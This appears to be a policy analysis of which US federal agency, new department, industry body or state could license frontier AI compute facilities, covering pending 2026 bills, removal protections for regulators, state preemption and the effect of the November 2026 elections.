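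The president can set up new offices but can't give them power over private companies unless a statute provides it. In September 2026, Trump announced plans for an AI Force and an AI czar to lead federal policy, according to ExecutiveGov. A czar could coordinate agencies and press for security terms in federal contracts, but could not fine an operator for lacking a license.

### What existing agencies could contribute

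The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security comes closest to doing the job now. It licenses exports of advanced chips, keeps the Entity List and enforces the November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, so it knows how to investigate owners and customers. But it has little experience judging whether a site could stop an AI agent, and it belongs to a department that also promotes American exports.

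It is also exposed to political pressure. According to Lau and colleagues, Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in November and got the job back 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. Officials might hesitate to refuse a license to one of Nvidia's biggest customers.

Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. It has relevant experts but no inspectors and no power to compel anyone. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a June 2026 House draft that would establish the center by statute. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and let the center pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows. At the earlier estimate of $300,000 per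 inspector, that budget could pay for about 330 inspectors. But the draft gives the center no authority over data centers. It would only have Congress's audit office report on whether current protections for model weights are sufficient.

The Energy Department runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers and the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has suitable engineers and secure buildings. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would use these resources to test AI systems. According to the bill's text, the department would have to start a testing program within 90 days, and anyone who deployed an advanced system without meeting the bill's requirements would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the energy secretary could change this definition only with Congress's approval, according to Congress Docket. Getting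 that approval is too slow for a threshold that needs regular updates. The department also promotes the AI industry. In 2025 it chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, so it could end up licensing its tenants.

The NRC has the most relevant inspection experience, but it has almost no expertise in AI clusters and is losing senior staff during its own overhaul. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) also licenses physical sites, including private hydropower dams, which its engineers inspect. Its work on data centers concerns the electricity grid, and it has ordered reliability standards for large computing loads. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Crowell & Moring say would direct FERC to protect other customers from the energy and transmission costs that data centers cause. FERC could supply a licensing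 authority with meter data and safe ramp rates, but its work on prices and reliability gives it no reason to examine who is training which models.

Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, mostly advises companies and helps them respond to attacks. The AI Kill Switch Act would route shutdown orders through CISA. The agency also has some experience enforcing security standards at private sites, because it inspected high-risk chemical plants until Congress let the program lapse in July 2023.

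The National Security Agency (NSA) has some of the government's best hackers. Senator Mark Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, introduced on July 21, 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Under the current voluntary process, companies may offer access up to 30 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the developer would not need approval or have to fix any problem the NSA found. The developer could release the model even if the tests were unfinished.

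A developer that withheld access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day while the model was available. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $100,000 about every minute. The bill would also create a public registry of frontier models and a board to decide how to identify them, both at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department.

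The NSA would be a poor licensing authority because it works in secret and could rarely publish the reasons for its decisions. Foreign customers might also avoid American data centers if a US spy agency could inspect those facilities at will. The NSA could instead provide the teams that stage test attacks, while another agency chooses the sites and decides what to do about the results.

### A new department

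The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need its authorization to develop or distribute certain advanced models, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. The department could inspect models before release and order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. A company that broke the law could lose its authorization. It could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution.

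These powers come close to a full license, but they cover models rather than compute facilities. An operator that only rented out chips would apparently not need authorization, though it would probably have to help carry out a disconnection order. Congress could fairly easily add facility licenses to the department's duties.

The department would first have to decide which systems to ban permanently and which to authorize. The sponsors' descriptions of the ban differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, applies it to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their September 23 release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted, applies it to systems that exceed human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. A system that only matched human performance would be illegal under the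 first definition and eligible for authorization under the second.

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called the proposed ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science. That objection applies much less to a facility license, which lets an operator keep working if it meets the conditions.

A new body could take its first staff from other agencies. The NRC opened in January 1975, about three months after Congress created it, because it inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing staff. A compute authority could take model testers from CAISI, ownership investigators from the export bureau and security inspectors from CISA. A new body staffed this way looks like the best option because it would have no duty to promote AI and would not depend entirely on new recruits. If Congress wanted licenses sooner, it could have Commerce issue them at first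 and set a date for moving the work to a separate body.

### Auditors instead of regulators

Leading AI companies have proposed an industry-run body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed the idea with the industry, according to King & Spalding. FINRA is a private organization that most US securities brokers must join. It writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

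An industry-run body for AI, similar to the brokerage industry's self-regulator FINRA, could hire quickly and pay market salaries. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while a body for frontier compute might have ten. Each operator would have reason to treat the others leniently and to support rules that kept out new competitors. Congress would also have to make membership compulsory and give a public agency final authority over halts and licenses.

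Obernolte's draft relies on private auditors but gives the government more control over them. CAISI would license the auditors and could revoke a license if an auditor lacked independence or used obsolete methods. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed auditor. Developers would apparently choose their own auditors, which invites leniency. The draft also protects auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they audited, which removes one incentive to be thorough.

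The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, is weaker because it is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A company that dismissed its auditor would not be violating any law, only its own commitment. The audits could still produce useful evidence for a later license.

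### Can the president fire the regulator?

Congress used to protect some regulators from political pressure by giving them fixed terms and limiting the grounds for dismissal. A president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump removed two members anyway in March 2025. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit was unconstitutional.

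The decision overruled a 1935 precedent and covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president may now dismiss the heads of many other independent agencies at will. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court preserved the independence of the Federal Reserve. But a compute authority would have little in common with a central bank, since granting licenses, imposing fines and ordering halts are executive work.

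This weakens the argument that the NRC or FERC should administer the license because they are independent. Trump had already dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. A commission still has some advantages over a single director because its members have to vote and can publish dissents. But if the president can replace any of them, the public has to rely more on other protections, such as published reasons for each license, review by independent judges and Senate confirmation of the authority's leaders.

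### State licenses and federal preemption

A state could pass its own facility license law without waiting for Congress. States already regulate land use and local electricity service, and Texas requires a way to disconnect large new customers from the grid. But state officials rarely have access to classified intelligence about the attackers an operator faces, and many states compete for data centers with tax breaks. An operator that disliked one state's conditions could build in another.

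Warner's other July bill, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, would rely heavily on states to enforce its reporting rules. Sites with a power demand of at least 25 MW, enough for about 18,000 chips, would report their energy and water use to the Energy Department and the EPA. A company that knowingly failed to report could face a penalty of up to $100,000 a day. King & Spalding found that the bill names no federal agency to collect penalties in states that choose not to enforce the rules, an omission a licensing law would need to avoid.

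The bill would also require the two agencies to publish the reports each year, including details of backup power that could help someone planning to sabotage a site. A license could let the authority keep such details confidential.

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without a new statute. His December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already preempt some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the FTC can preempt state laws on their own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can, but has been reluctant to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban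 on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Obernolte's draft would preempt state laws aimed specifically at AI model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which he and Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November, Trahan proposed changing the bill so that stronger state laws would survive, though she had not released the full text.

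The FRONTIER Act would probably allow a state license that required guards, shutdown equipment and customer checks, at least for an operator that only rented out chips. A developer running its own cluster could argue that a state's reporting conditions were duties on an AI developer. Obernolte's draft poses a greater risk to state licenses, because a court might treat limits on a training cluster as limits on developing models.

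*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 debate between state and industry representatives. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to the three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wanted one national standard because conflicting rules cost companies money. Even Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and those risks are the main reason to license frontier compute facilities.

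Nuclear law is a sensible model for dividing authority between the federal government and the states. The federal government controls radiation safety, but the Supreme Court held in 1983 that California could block new nuclear plants on economic grounds. A federal compute license could set the rules on security, customers and halts, while states kept control of land, water and electricity costs. This would spare operators conflicting halt orders from the two governments.

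### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), which relied on the Associated Press's race calls. When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will choose committee chairs, decide which bills reach a vote, and be able to demand documents from agencies and AI companies.

Trump keeps his veto, and he told an interviewer that he would become "Mr. Veto" but would probably make deals at some point. By December 1, Democrats held at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats, voting together, would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four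 Republicans even if Trump didn't object.

The elections also affect who would run a new authority, because Trump's nominees for senior posts will need some Democratic votes. They have also led to a dispute over which committees should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, has not ruled out a special panel, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. The result of this dispute could influence which agency administers the license, since a committee has reason to give new powers to an agency it already oversees.
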